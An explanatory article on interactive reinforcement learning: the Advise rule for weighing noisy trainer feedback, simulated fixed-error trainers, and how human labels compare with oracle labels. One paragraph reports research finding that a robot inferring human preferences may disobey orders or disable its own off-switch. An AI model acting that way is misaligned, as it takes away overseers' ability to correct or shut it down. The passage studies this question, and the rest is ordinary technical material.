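# Simulated trainers and real human errors in interactive reinforcement learning

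## How an agent learns from a trainer it does not fully trust

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, the agent, learns a task by trying actions and collecting rewards. In interactive reinforcement learning, a trainer, who may be a person or another program, watches the agent and gives it advice while it learns. Good advice can spare the agent much trial and error. Trainers make mistakes, so some methods give less weight to a trainer who is often wrong, which requires a figure for how often the trainer is right. Researchers mostly test these methods with a simulated trainer, a program that stands in for a person. It takes correct answers from a source called the oracle and reverses some of them at random.

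### The learning loop

At each step the agent observes a state, a description of its situation, and picks an action. The environment responds with a new state and a numerical reward. Much of this literature uses a small version of Pac-Man, where the state consists of the positions of Pac-Man, the ghost and the remaining food pellets, and the actions are the four directions. In *Policy Shaping With Human Teachers* (Cederborg, Grover and colleagues, 2015), the agent gained 500 points for clearing the board and 10 for each pellet, and lost 500 when the ghost caught it and 1 for every time step.

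The agent's policy is the rule that sets the probability of each action in each state. Learning means finding a policy that collects as much reward as possible over the long run. Many agents do this by keeping a table of values Q(s, a), each an estimate of the total reward that will follow from taking action a in state s. Najar and Chetouani (2020), in *Reinforcement learning with human advice*, set out the standard update, called Q-learning. After a step that earns reward r and leads to state s′, the agent changes its estimate to

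Q(s, a) + α × (r + γ × max Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a)),

where max Q(s′, a′) is the value of the best action in the new state. The learning rate α sets how far one experience moves the estimate. The factor γ, between 0 and 1, sets how much later rewards count. (Textbooks call γ the discount factor; it has nothing to do with discounting a trainer.) To act, the agent turns the values into probabilities, for instance by giving each action a share proportional to e^Q(s, a). It then mostly takes the action that looks best and sometimes tries another. Early on the table holds almost no information, and this is when a trainer can help most.

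### What the trainer can say

Evaluative feedback is a judgement of what the agent has just done, such as "right" or "wrong". Action advice is a suggestion of what to do next. Bignold, Cruz and colleagues (2020), in *Human Engagement Providing Evaluative and Informative Advice for Interactive Reinforcement Learning*, point out that a person only has to recognise a good or bad result to judge an action, but has to know the right action beforehand to suggest one. A suggestion also carries more information. With eight possible actions, it provides three bits, compared with one bit for "right" or "wrong".

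Preference labels apply to longer stretches of behaviour. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) showed people pairs of clips, each one or two seconds long, and had them choose the better one, call them equal or decline to compare them. They then trained a neural network to learn a reward function that would explain the choices. In its basic form, the model predicts that a person will prefer clip 1 with probability e^R1 / (e^R1 + e^R2), where R1 and R2 are the predicted rewards summed over each clip. The agent trains on the predicted reward and does not need access to the true one.

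*Reward Learning from Multiple Feedback Types* (2025) distinguishes six types of feedback, including demonstrations, corrections and verbal descriptions, and simulates all six with an expert model.

A designer also has to decide which part of the learning process the advice should change. *A Survey on Interactive Reinforcement Learning* (Arzate Cruz and Igarashi, 2020) sorts methods by whether the advice changes the reward function, the policy, the exploration or the value estimates. Designers have traditionally added advice to the reward, but they must then decide how many points a "that's right" is worth, and the trainer's words don't give a number. This section's main method avoids the conversion by treating each label as evidence about which action is good.

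### Why reliability needs a number

An agent that follows all of its trainer's advice repeats the trainer's mistakes. *Improving interactive reinforcement learning* (2019) tested an agent that took action advice without any filter. When 95% of the advice was correct, the agent learned about as well as one with a perfect trainer. At 80%, it did about as well as one with no trainer. A setting that let the agent disregard some of the advice recovered part of the lost benefit.

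*Should Robots be Obedient?* (Milli et al., 2017) analyses a simplified game in which a person who knows the true reward, but sometimes errs, gives a robot orders. A robot that infers the person's preferences from the orders and acts on its best estimate never does worse on average than one that simply obeys, and it does better when the person is not perfectly rational. But the proof assumes that the robot has the right model of the person. If the model leaves out something the person cares about, the robot disobeys more than it should and can do worse than the obedient one. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) also finds that, when the person has limited rationality, a robot that is certain about that person's preferences may disable its own off-switch.

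An agent will follow its trainer's mistakes if it overestimates the trainer's reliability, and ignore valid corrections if it underestimates it.

### The Advise rule

In 2013 Griffith, Subramanian and colleagues, in *Policy Shaping*, proposed a rule called Advise for weighing feedback that may be wrong. After an action, the trainer may say "right" or "wrong". The likelihood L is the probability that the trainer gives any feedback on a step. The consistency C is the probability that a piece of feedback agrees with the correct answer. The definition of C assumes that the trainer knows the right answer and that noise sometimes reverses it on the way to the agent.

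(Papers differ on what to call this. Bignold and colleagues describe Advise as a method that takes suggested actions, although its inventors used "right" and "wrong" labels. Anyone comparing results should check what the trainer in each experiment actually supplied.)

Suppose the trainer has labelled one action in one state "right" r times and "wrong" w times. If the action is good, each "right" had probability C and each "wrong" had probability 1 − C, so the whole record had probability C^r × (1 − C)^w. If the action is bad, the two swap places and the record had probability (1 − C)^r × C^w. Multiplying the labels together like this is legitimate only if they are independent, meaning that one mistake makes the next neither more nor less likely. Advise also starts from even odds that the action is good, so the prior of one half cancels out of Bayes' rule:

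P(good) = C^r (1 − C)^w / (C^r (1 − C)^w + (1 − C)^r C^w)

Dividing top and bottom by C^w (1 − C)^w, and writing D for r − w, gives the rule in its usual form:

**P(good) = C^D / (C^D + (1 − C)^D)**

If an action has three "right" labels and no "wrong" ones, and C = 0.8, the probability that the action is good is 0.512 / (0.512 + 0.008), or about 0.985. With C = 0.7, the same labels give 0.927. With C = 0.5, the trainer's labels are random, so the probability stays at 0.5 however many the agent receives.

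The formula uses only the difference D, so thirteen "right" labels against ten "wrong" ones give the same 0.985 as three against none, although the first record looks much more like guesswork. The formula cannot account for this because C was fixed before the labels came in.

L is also absent from the formula and affects only how fast evidence builds up. After n visits to a good action, the expected value of D is n × L × (2C − 1). With C = 0.8, D should reach 3 after about ten visits if the trainer comments on half the steps, and after about fifty if the trainer comments on a tenth of them.

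### Mixing the feedback with the agent's own policy

The agent also learns its own policy from reward. For each action, Advise multiplies the probability from this policy by the one estimated from the trainer's labels, then rescales the results so that they sum to one. This is the best way to combine two sources that are independent given the truth. Actions without labels all get the same neutral factor, so the agent's own policy is unchanged in states where the trainer has given no labels.

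Published versions differ in what they multiply, and the difference is large. Cederborg and colleagues use P(good) directly. Griffith and colleagues add the assumption that each state has exactly one best action, which makes a label on one action count as evidence about all the others. Their feedback policy gives action a the probability

C^D(a) × (1 − C)^(sum of D over the other actions),

up to rescaling, and this is the same as making each action's share proportional to (C / (1 − C))^D(a).

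Suppose an agent gives "right turn" a probability of 0.2 and spreads the other 0.8 over three unlabelled actions. The trainer then praises the turn three times, with C = 0.8. Under the version of Cederborg and colleagues, the turn's factor is 0.985 against 0.5 for each other action, and its probability rises to 0.33. Under the single-best-action version, the factors are 64 against 1, and its probability rises to 0.94. Praise can at most double an action's probability relative to an unlabelled action in the first version, but has no such limit in the second. Two papers can therefore both report "Advise with C = 0.8" and have agents that respond very differently to the same mistaken feedback.

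### The weight of a label

The rule is easiest to handle as odds. Dividing P(good) by P(bad) gives (C / (1 − C))^D, and taking logarithms gives

log-odds that the action is good = D × ln(C / (1 − C)).

Each "right" label therefore adds ln(C / (1 − C)), the label's weight, to the log-odds, and each "wrong" label subtracts the same amount.

| Assumed C | Weight of one label | P(good) after one "right" | P(good) after three "right" |
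|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | −1.39 | 0.20 | 0.015 |
| 0.5 | 0 | 0.50 | 0.500 |
| 0.6 | 0.41 | 0.60 | 0.771 |
| 0.7 | 0.85 | 0.70 | 0.927 |
| 0.8 | 1.39 | 0.80 | 0.985 |
| 0.9 | 2.20 | 0.90 | 0.999 |

The weight grows without limit as C approaches 1, so if an agent assumes its trainer is flawless, no number of correct labels can outweigh a single wrong one. When C is below 0.5, the weight is negative and the agent treats "right" as "wrong". In *Reinforcement Learning with Feedback from Multiple Humans with Diverse Skills*, Yamagata, McConville and Santos-Rodríguez (2021) found that simulated trainers with C = 0.2 and C = 0.8 helped their agent about equally once it had learned which was which.

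The same weight is much older than Advise. Berend and Kontorovich (2013), in *Consistency of weighted majority votes*, trace it to a 1982 result by Nitzan and Paroush on committees of experts. If the experts err independently, both answers are equally likely beforehand, and each expert's accuracy p is known, then weighting each vote by ln(p / (1 − p)) gives the fewest wrong decisions. Berend and Kontorovich bound the error of such a vote by a quantity to which each expert contributes (p − 0.5) × ln(p / (1 − p)). By that measure, one label at 0.8 accuracy counts as much as about ten at 0.6. They also remark that only the independence assumption is truly restrictive, since an uneven prior is easy to correct with data.

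### When the estimate is wrong

If the agent has the wrong value for C, the probability that the trainer's label is correct, it gives every label the wrong weight. Suppose the trainer is correct 60% of the time and the agent assumes 80%. After three "right" labels for an action, the agent puts the chance that the action is right at 98.5%, when it should be 77.1%. More labels raise its confidence faster than the evidence justifies. If the trainer is instead correct 80% of the time and the agent assumes 60%, the same three labels bring its estimate to only 77.1%, and it makes too little use of good advice. Griffith and colleagues found that overestimating C sped up learning in their games, but they warn that it can produce a poor policy, especially when feedback is rare.

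Later work estimates C while the agent learns. Yamagata and colleagues' method starts with a guess for C and uses the labels and the agent's own policy to compute the probability that each labelled action is the best one. It then re-estimates C as the expected share of labels that are correct. If an action is best with probability 0.9, and has four "right" labels and one "wrong", the new estimate is (4 × 0.9 + 1 × 0.1) / 5 = 0.74. The method repeats these two steps and averages over the actions the agent meets. *Active Query Selection for Crowd-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Erskine, Yamagata and Santos-Rodríguez, 2025) compared agents that estimated C with agents that kept it fixed at 0.8. The fixed agents did badly when the true value was 0.6, 0.4 or 0.2, while the estimating agents coped with all of these values. An agent that already had the correct value did best.

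Wei, Kessler Faulkner and Thomaz (2021), in *Extending Policy Shaping to Continuous State Spaces*, applied C to neural networks, which can generalise from labelled states to similar ones. Christiano and colleagues made a similar allowance for error in preference learning. They assumed a 10% chance that a person answers at random, which caps the model's predicted probability for any choice at 95%. By 2026, reliability estimates were also being used to train language models, and *Trust, Don't Trust, or Flip* (2026) describes a method that learns a separate trust value, positive or negative, for each source of preferences.

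Advise and the extensions described here still assume that a trainer's errors are independent and equally likely each time. Yamagata, Erskine and Wei and their colleagues also tested them with simulated trainers that made errors of this kind. Cederborg and colleagues concede in a footnote that a person who misjudges an action once may well misjudge it again, and Griffith and colleagues doubted that a static C would be enough for real humans. Bignold and colleagues add that results from a simulated trainer may not hold if people differ from it in accuracy or engagement.

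## Testing a method with a fixed error rate

Most robustness tests of Advise and similar methods follow one recipe: lower the simulated trainer's accuracy and measure how well the agent still learns.

### The procedure

1. Obtain the correct answers. The oracle has to judge any action in any state the agent may reach. Researchers label the states by hand, write a rule that solves the task, or train an agent beforehand and treat its choices as correct. For preference labels they usually take the true reward function and call the clip with the higher total the better one.
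2. Choose the likelihood L and the consistency C. Most tests use several values of each and include a perfect trainer for reference.
3. Drop and flip answers as the agent learns. After each action the program gives feedback with probability L. If it does, it looks up the correct answer and reverses it with probability 1 − C. Every draw is independent of the others.
4. Repeat. Chance affects both the agent and the trainer, so the researcher wipes the agent's memory, changes the random seed and starts again, sometimes hundreds of times, then averages the results.
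5. Compare. Each method faces the same values of L and C, and an agent without a trainer serves as the baseline.

With L = 0.5 and C = 0.8, a hundred actions produce about forty correct labels, ten reversed ones and fifty silences.

Reversing an answer has an obvious meaning only when there are two possible answers. If a trainer suggests one of eight actions, there are seven ways to be wrong, and some may be nearly as good as the right action while others end the game. An accuracy figure for action advice is incomplete unless the researcher explains how the program picks its wrong suggestions.

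### Pac-Man and Frogger

Griffith and colleagues tested Advise in 2013 on small versions of Pac-Man and Frogger. The Pac-Man board was a 5 × 5 grid with two pellets and one ghost. In Frogger, a frog had to cross a 4 × 4 grid with two cars and two water hazards. It gained 500 points for getting across, lost 500 if a car hit it or it landed in the water, and lost 1 for every time step. Before the experiments, a person labelled the best action in every state, and these labels served as the oracle.

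Griffith and colleagues added Advise to an agent that used Bayesian Q-learning, which keeps a probability distribution for each value Q(s, a) instead of the single estimate kept by ordinary Q-learning. They compared Advise with three older ways of using feedback. All three convert "right" into a positive number and "wrong" into its negative. Each also has an influence weight that grows when the trainer comments and fades over time, but the three methods use this weight differently.

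- Reward shaping multiplies the points by the influence weight and adds the result to the reward from the environment.
- Action biasing leaves the reward alone and adds the weighted points to an action's estimated value only when the agent is choosing what to do.
- Control sharing sometimes lets the feedback decide outright. The influence weight sets the probability that the agent takes the action with the best feedback.

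Each result is an average over 500 runs of 300 episodes. Each score is the total reward relative to the agent without a trainer, as a share of the maximum possible. Zero means the trainer made no difference, and a negative score means the agent would have done better alone.

| Setting | Game | Action biasing | Control sharing | Reward shaping | Advise |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ideal (L = 1.0, C = 1.0) | Pac-Man | 0.58 | 0.34 | 0.54 | 0.77 |
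| | Frogger | 0.16 | 0.07 | 0.11 | 0.45 |
| Reduced consistency (L = 1.0, C = 0.55) | Pac-Man | −0.33 | −2.87 | −0.47 | −0.01 |
| | Frogger | 0.05 | −0.32 | 0.00 | 0.02 |
| Reduced frequency (L = 0.1, C = 1.0) | Pac-Man | 0.16 | 0.01 | 0.14 | 0.21 |
| | Frogger | 0.04 | 0.02 | 0.03 | 0.16 |
| Moderate (L = 0.5, C = 0.8) | Pac-Man | 0.25 | −0.18 | 0.17 | 0.13 |
| | Frogger | 0.09 | 0.01 | 0.05 | 0.22 |

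In the original table, the headings for the two middle settings contradict each other. The column titled "Reduced Consistency" lists L = 0.1 and C = 1.0, and the column titled "Reduced Frequency" lists L = 1.0 and C = 0.55, so either the titles or the values are in the wrong order. If the values were in the right order, control sharing would have scored −2.87 with a trainer that never made a mistake. The paper's text also attributes its most extreme failure to reduced consistency, and its comments on the learning curves fit the titles. The rows above therefore follow the titles.

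Advise had the best score in six of the eight comparisons. Action biasing beat it in the moderate Pac-Man setting, by 0.25 to 0.13, and by a small margin in Frogger when C was 0.55. The Pac-Man gap is too large to be due to sampling error, since the standard deviations were 0.04 and 0.08 over 500 runs and both averages are therefore accurate to well under 0.01. Griffith and colleagues suggest that feedback was frequent enough in that setting for action biasing's extra push towards the goal to outweigh the harm from relying too heavily on feedback.

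At C = 0.55, Advise scored about zero in both games. Each label then has a weight of only ln(0.55 / 0.45), or 0.20, compared with 1.39 at C = 0.8, so the agent learned almost nothing from its trainer. Advise was "robust" here in the sense that a bad trainer did not cause the losses that the other methods suffered in Pac-Man.

The comparison also favoured Advise by giving it the true value of C in every feedback setting. Griffith and colleagues tuned the other methods' parameters by hand for the ideal case and kept them when the feedback got worse. They acknowledge that other parameter values might have done better, and a follow-up with action biasing supports this. In Pac-Man, making each label worth 1,000 points beat the baseline in the moderate setting but did far worse than the baseline at C = 0.55, where the best choice was to make labels worth nothing. Part of Advise's lead therefore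 came from knowing the error rate. Griffith and colleagues reply that knowing C would not have shown how to set the other methods' three parameters. That is a fair point in favour of Advise's design, but comparing the methods on equal terms would require retuning the others for each feedback setting, or running Advise with an estimated C.

The experiments also tested Advise with wrong values of C, in the moderate setting where the true value was 0.8. An agent that assumed 0.55 learned about as slowly as one with no trainer. An agent that assumed 1.0, and so treated every label as correct, learned faster than one that used the true value. In these games, then, the moderate setting was a weak test of a method's ability to discount bad feedback.

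Griffith and colleagues tested whether the settings would carry over to a larger version of Frogger, with a 6 × 6 grid, four cars and 33,360 states. This time they built the oracle automatically, by training the underlying agent 500 times for 50,000 episodes and taking the action with the highest value in each state. With L = 0.5 and C = 0.8, Advise still beat the baseline, while the other three methods had almost no effect. Their influence weights faded at a rate that suited the small game, but the larger one took much longer to learn. C describes only the trainer, so it needed no adjustment.

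### A grid of thirty-six trainers

Testing four error rates can show that a method fails somewhere between two of them, but finding where requires testing more closely spaced rates. *An Evaluation Methodology for Interactive Reinforcement Learning with Simulated Users* (Bignold, Cruz and colleagues, 2021) sets out a general procedure for such tests. The researcher models the trainer, decides how its advice enters the learning process, then varies the trainer's characteristics and records the effect on the agent.

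They illustrated it with Mountain Car, a standard test problem in which a car at the bottom of a valley has too little power to drive straight up the hill, so it has to rock back and forth to build up speed. Their oracle was a single rule that approved any action that accelerated the car in the direction it was already moving. The agent lost one point per step until it reached the goal, and the trainer's feedback added or subtracted another point.

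Bignold and colleagues varied accuracy (the equivalent of C) and availability (the equivalent of L) from 0% to 100% in steps of 20%. Combining the six values of each gave 36 simulated trainers. They ran 100 experiments with each trainer, and the agent had 100 episodes in each experiment to learn the task.

When the trainer was always available, performance got worse quickly as the accuracy of its feedback fell. The largest drop came at 40% accuracy, where most of the feedback was wrong. When the advice was accurate, a little of it sped up learning a great deal, and further advice helped less and less.

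The break occurs where it does because of how this agent uses feedback. If the trainer has availability L and accuracy A, a good action earns an average bonus of L × (2A − 1) points, and a bad action loses the same amount. At full availability, the bonus is +0.2 at 60% accuracy and −0.2 at 40%, where the trainer rewards bad driving on average. The grid has no trainer at 50%, so the results show only that the break lies between 60% and 40%. A different method would break elsewhere. Advise, with C correctly set to 0.4, would treat "right" as "wrong" and still learn from its trainer. This agent could not do that because it had no way to tell the trainer's points from the environment's.

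(The grid is also a little smaller than it looks. At 0% availability a trainer never comments, so its accuracy makes no difference and six of the 36 trainers are the same.)

A sweep like this also lets researchers put off measuring how accurate human trainers are. Bignold and colleagues suggest simulating many levels of accuracy and using the results to infer how the agent would do with a person at any of them. The inference works only if a person who is right 80% of the time affects the agent the same way as a program that is right 80% of the time.

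### Why researchers simulate the trainer

The most obvious reason for simulating a trainer is the scale of these experiments. Griffith and colleagues' main comparison involved four methods, two games, four settings and 500 runs of 300 episodes, which comes to 4.8 million episodes for a trainer to watch. *CueLearner* (2025), which describes a way for robots to learn from relative feedback, reports smaller experiments, averaged over five random seeds. It still calls using human annotators for all these runs "impractical", and keeps real human feedback for a final navigation experiment.

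Bignold and colleagues make the fullest case for simulated trainers. People cost money and take time to recruit and train, and a trial with them may need ethics approval. They also differ in accuracy, speed and teaching style all at once, so it is hard to tell which difference affected the agent. With a simulated trainer, the researcher can change one of these and keep the rest constant. Someone who trains a second agent has already learned from the first how the task works, and may also be tired or bored, which biases any comparison between the two agents. A researcher can reset a simulated trainer after every run.

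The argument that human feedback takes too much time is much stronger for methods that need a label on every step than for methods that need a few hundred in total. Hussonnois, Karimpanal and Rana (2026) simulated the human feedback in *Leveraging Human Feedback for Semantically-Relevant Skill Discovery* "to facilitate experimentation and reproducibility". They also ran one small trial in which they did the labelling themselves, and gave 400 labels in about 20 minutes. At that pace, a person would take about 70 minutes to give the 1,400 labels in each of their main runs. That adds up over many runs, but it is far less time than feedback on 4.8 million episodes would take.

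Bignold and colleagues call the results of simulation "indicative" and recommend it for the early stages of development, but they write that simulated users are "no replacement for actual humans". They also note that a simulated trainer needs at least a partial solution to the task, so it can only test an agent on problems that someone already understands. Their paper lists seven human characteristics that may matter: accuracy, availability, delay, limited knowledge, preconceptions about the task, a preference for praise or criticism, and goals that drift over time. The Mountain Car experiment varies the first two.

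Many methods never get past the early stage. Muslimani and Taylor (2024), in *Leveraging Sub-Optimal Data for Human-in-the-Loop Reinforcement Learning*, surveyed 45 studies of preference learning from 2012 to 2024 and found that fewer than half had tested their algorithms on people other than their own authors. Of the studies with human participants, only 41% included non-experts. *Reward Learning through Ranking Mean Squared Error* (2026) cites the survey and warns that methods developed only on simulated feedback may fail with real people, whose feedback is inconsistent and biased.

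### Five assumptions in the fixed-rate trainer

In line with their definition of C, Griffith and colleagues attribute wrong labels to "noise in the feedback channel", not to the person. This describes transmission errors well, such as those on a bad telephone line, but applying it to a person's own mistakes requires five assumptions.

1. The correct answer is known, and there is only one. Many states have several equally good actions. If a pellet lies one square up and one square to the right, Pac-Man can go up first or right first. Griffith and colleagues' oracle accepted one best action per state, so they added a penalty of 10 points to every other action that was equally good. In other words, they changed the game until it agreed with the trainer. Without the penalty, the trainer would have called some perfectly good moves "wrong", and the agent's own experience would have contradicted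 it. When a reviewer objected that people may know more than one good action, Griffith and colleagues answered that a person would choose one of them far more often than the others. They added that Advise would still come to favour all the actions the person approved, only more slowly. Even where the answer looks simple, an oracle and a person may differ. Hussonnois and colleagues knew their task well, yet their labels disagreed with the simulated ones 30% of the time.

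2. Errors are equally likely in both directions. The program calls a good action "wrong" as often as it calls a bad one "right". Suppose a lenient trainer approves every good action and also half of the bad ones. If the agent tries good and bad actions equally often, this trainer is right 75% of the time, the same as a fixed-rate trainer with C = 0.75. But the lenient trainer's "wrong" is always correct, and its "right" is correct only two times in three. A single value of C gives both labels the same weight.

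3. Feedback arrives at once. The program comments on the action the agent has just taken, before the agent takes another. A person needs time to react, and by then the agent may have moved on, so it has to work out which action the person meant. This is the problem of credit assignment. Griffith and colleagues write that it "naturally arises with learning from real human feedback" and leave it for future work.

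4. Errors are independent. The program makes a fresh draw each time, so repetition corrects its mistakes. With C = 0.8, one label is wrong 20% of the time, but the majority of five labels on the same action is wrong only 6% of the time, and the majority of eleven about 1%. Griffith and colleagues rely on this when they argue that, given enough time, an agent will receive enough information to find the best policy for any L above zero and any C other than 0.5. A person who misunderstands one state in five will give the same wrong answer there on every visit, and more labels will only make the agent more confident in the mistake.

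5. The error rate never changes. It is the same in easy states and hard ones, and the same in the first minute and the last. One of the paper's reviewers raised a case that breaks this assumption on purpose. To teach a rat to pull a chain, a trainer rewards it for approaching the chain, then only for touching it, and finally only for pulling it. Judged against the final goal, the early praise is an error that later disappears. Griffith and colleagues replied that such feedback guides exploration, and that once it stops, the agent's own learning should produce the right behaviour. They offered no experiment on this point. Advise adds up all the labels an action has ever received, so ten early "rights" need ten later "wrongs" to cancel them.

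These assumptions make the trainer easy to program and the results easy to reproduce. Advise is based on the same assumptions, so testing it with fixed-rate flips shows whether it works when those assumptions are true.

### Random flips in 2026

Testing with a fixed error rate is still standard. *Broad-Persistent Advising in Interactive Reinforcement Learning via Latent State Encoding* (Liang and Cruz, 2026) describes an agent that stores action advice and reuses it in similar states. The simulated trainer gives advice half the time, with accuracy fixed at either 100% or 90%. A trained neural network serves as the oracle, and the results are averages over nine seeds. At 90% accuracy, in a task where a four-legged robot learns to walk, the method remained sensitive to bad advice. Liang and Cruz explain that it retrieves old advice without judging its quality. The trainer makes its errors independently,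 but the agent reused stored advice more than 100,000 times on average in this task, so one bad suggestion could recur many times and the errors the agent received would no longer be independent.

Researchers who train language models on preferences use the same kind of test. *PLC-DPO* (2026) takes pairs of responses in which one is labelled as better, and swaps the labels independently at rates of 0%, 5%, 10%, 20% and 30%. It uses the same random seed for every method, so they all receive the same corrupted data. This is good practice, and it is easier here than in a game, where each agent visits different states. But the experiment takes the original labels, which come from ratings, as given, so the 0% condition contains whatever errors the ratings had. If a fifth of the original labels were wrong, swapping 30% at random would leave 38% wrong.

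Other papers combine flips with additional kinds of error, following a 2021 benchmark called B-Pref. *To Go Far, Go Together* (2026) simulates a short-sighted and inconsistent trainer that skips some comparisons and calls others equal, then flips each remaining preference with a fixed probability. In *Deployable Human Preference Alignment in Robotics* (2026), Kim, Lee and colleagues draw one of five B-Pref error types at random for each label. They test two error intensities, which change 16% and 28% of the labels, and leave real human preferences to future work.

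Li, Kethireddy and Das (2026), in *Evaluating Feature Dependent Noise in Preference-based Reinforcement Learning*, reviewed methods designed to withstand wrong preference labels and found that the methods' good results came from tests that flipped labels at a fixed rate. Their own tests dropped the assumption that every label is equally likely to be wrong, and focused on RIME, a method that removes or corrects labels its reward model rates as implausible. They trained RIME on simulated walking and running tasks with 10% to 40% of the labels wrong, and varied which labels were wrong.

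Two trainers with the same error rate can have very different effects on the same method, depending on which pairs of clips they mislabel. In the running task, RIME's agent averaged a return of 473 when 30% of the labels were flipped at random, but 182 when the same share of errors fell on the pairs that the reward model was least able to tell apart. At 40%, the returns were 309 with random flips and 2 with errors on those pairs. Non-random errors can also do less harm than random flips. In the walking task at 40%, the average return was 120 with random flips and 360 with errors concentrated on pairs of similar clips. Li and colleagues suggest that similar clips tend to have similar rewards, so choosing the wrong one misleads the agent less. These averages come from only five runs and vary widely, but the largest gaps are too big to put down to chance.

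## Checking that the oracle is the right yardstick

To measure how often a human trainer is wrong, a researcher compares the trainer's labels with an oracle's. If the oracle rejects good actions, a trainer who correctly approves them is counted as wrong. This happened in an early test of Advise with human trainers. Their labels helped the agent more than those of an oracle built from a policy that always won.

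### People and an oracle judge the same games

For their 2015 paper, Cederborg and colleagues recruited 26 volunteers from a university campus. Each volunteer played Pac-Man for five minutes, practised on one video, and then judged two five-minute videos of games on two different boards. Pac-Man stopped after every action, giving the volunteer time to press one key for "correct action" or another for "bad action". The experimenters themselves had played the games in the videos, and all the volunteers judged the same moves.

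The oracle labelled these moves too. Cederborg and colleagues built it by running Q-learning until they had a policy that always won. The oracle labelled a move "right" if it matched this policy and "wrong" otherwise. It gave no label to moves that had never come up during Q-learning.

Each set of labels then went to a new agent that learned from reward and used Advise with C set to 0.7. The agent had all the labels from the start and played 1,000 games. Its score was the reward it could expect per game if it always took the action it rated highest, averaged over the 1,000 games. Q-learning always mastered these boards eventually, so the score mainly reflects how fast the agent learned.

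| Source of labels | Board 2 | Board 3 |
|---|---|---|
| No trainer | 426 | 354 |
| Oracle | 444 | 372 |
| People | 462 | 413 |

The oracle's labels raised the score by 18 points on each board. The people's labels raised it by 36 and 59, although Cederborg and colleagues had predicted that people would do worse than the oracle. (The averages for people come from 780 runs but only 26 volunteers, so they are less certain than the published margins of error suggest.)

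Cederborg and colleagues found that the oracle had rejected moves that led to a win by a different route from its own. Its labels still helped overall, because they were right when only one move would escape the ghost and never approved a step into the ghost. But a person could approve of several good strategies.

This could slow the agent down. Suppose the agent gives each of the four directions a probability of 0.25, and the video shows a good move that is not the oracle's choice. With C = 0.7, one "right" from a person raises that move's probability to 0.32, while one "wrong" from the oracle lowers it to 0.17. The agent also can't tell from the oracle's label which move would have been labeled "right".

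This explanation is plausible, but the experiment did not test it. Testing it would have required a second oracle that accepted every winning move. There are at least two other possible explanations. People may have supplied more labels than the oracle. They stayed silent about 30% of the time, but the paper does not report how often the oracle did. A generous trainer also had an advantage, because the play in the videos was better than random and an agent learned more when every filmed move was labelled "good" than when every one was labelled "bad".

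### What the recorded videos left out

In this experiment, Pac-Man waited for the volunteer to respond, and the videos ran the same way whatever the volunteer pressed. The results therefore cannot show how late people's feedback arrives when the agent is live, or whether people judge the same move differently once the agent has improved.

Cederborg and colleagues had a good reason to use recordings. With live agents, each volunteer would have judged different moves, and some would have had more useful moves to label. But their conclusion that Advise's assumptions about people are "reasonable" goes further than their design allows, because they had removed time pressure and the changing learner, both of which could break those assumptions.

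The experiment also does not show how accurate people are. Cederborg and colleagues chose C = 0.7 in advance and measured the quality of the labels only through the agent's score.

### How a faultless trainer can score 70%

Suppose a researcher measures a person's accuracy by having the person and an oracle of this kind judge the same 100 moves. Fifty moves match the oracle's policy, 30 differ from it but are just as good, and 20 are bad. A person who makes no mistakes approves the 80 good moves, but the oracle approves only the 50 that match its policy. They disagree on 30 moves, so a researcher who trusts the oracle will conclude that the person is wrong 30% of the time.

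All 30 disagreements also go in the same direction. The person approved 30 of the 50 moves the oracle labeled "bad" and rejected none of the moves it labeled "good". Because the oracle was too strict, the researcher may wrongly report that people are too lenient.

Most people make some real mistakes as well. If the oracle is wrong about a share m of the moves, and the person is right with probability p whether or not the oracle is, the expected agreement is

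A = p × (1 − m) + (1 − p) × m.

The second term is there because the two also agree when both are wrong. Solving for p gives

p = (A − m) / (1 − 2m).

If the oracle is wrong 30% of the time (m = 0.3), a person who is right 90% of the time will agree with it 66% of the time. An agent that used 0.66 as its value of C would give this person's labels less than a third of the weight it would give them with the correct value, 0.9. The researcher can estimate m by checking a random sample of the oracle's answers by hand.

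### When people prefer one good policy to another

An oracle that accepts every optimal action avoids this problem, but people may have reasons to prefer one optimal action to another. In *Policy Shaping in Domains with Multiple Optimal Policies* (Sahni, Harrison and colleagues, 2016), ten graduate students gave positive and negative feedback to an agent in two grid worlds, each with two equally short paths to the goal. In one grid the paths were identical, and no student preferred either. In the other, pits lined one of the paths. An agent that never strays from its path earns the same reward on both, but one that still tries random moves will sometimes fall into a pit.

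Six of the ten students said they preferred the safer path, mostly because it was less dangerous. The other four had no preference, and one participant wanted the agent to know more than one path. With only ten people, the 95% confidence interval for the 60% figure runs from about 26% to 88%. The figure also comes from interviews after the session, so it reflects the preferences students stated, not the labels they gave.

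If one of those six students labels a step onto the risky path "wrong", an oracle that accepts every optimal action will record an error. But the oracle's answer is correct only for an agent that has finished learning, and the student's label is sensible advice for one that is still exploring.

Sahni and colleagues then simulated several feedback strategies in *Policy Shaping from Simulated Critique in Domains with Multiple Optimal Policies*. In the grid with pits, the agent learned fastest from oracles that favoured the safe path. Even an oracle that favoured the risky path taught it faster than one that approved both. The agent's average reward was measurably below the optimum until episode 109 with the risky-path oracle, and until episode 177 with the oracle that approved both. Sahni and colleagues explain that approving only one path limits how much the agent has to explore. When they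 started the agent at random places in a larger grid with pits, the oracle that approved every optimal action did better than those that favoured one policy, because the agent had to know how to act everywhere.

That larger grid has 57 states with two optimal actions each, so it has 2^57 (about 144 quadrillion) optimal policies. An oracle built from one of them rejects an optimal action in each of the 57 states.

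These simulations weaken the usual explanation of the Pac-Man result, since approving more good actions does not always help an agent learn faster. Sahni and colleagues suggest that the volunteers may instead have guided the agent towards policies that were easier to learn. They also report that the volunteers made slips, such as pressing the wrong key or looking away from the screen, which makes the result more surprising. But an oracle that teaches well may still be a poor yardstick for human errors, because it can speed up learning by rejecting a good path, and a person who approves that path then looks mistaken.

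### Labels that contradict the reward more often than not

Yang, Hsu and colleagues (June 2026), in *From Reward-Free Representations to Preferences*, compared human preference labels with the usual oracle, the total reward of each clip. In the task, Adroit Pen, a simulated robot hand turns a pen to a target position. The labels contradicted the reward 60% of the time in the pen-human dataset and 55% of the time in the pen-cloned dataset, compared with about 50% expected from guessing.

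Yang and colleagues call the labels "exceptionally noisy" and conclude that label quality is the main limit on their method in this task. They also flipped labels at random in tasks with a simulated four-legged robot, and found that all the preference-based methods they tested got worse as the flip rate approached 50%. Human error rates can be much lower on other tasks, and *Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari* (2018) estimated that its labellers' error rate was between 5% and 10%.

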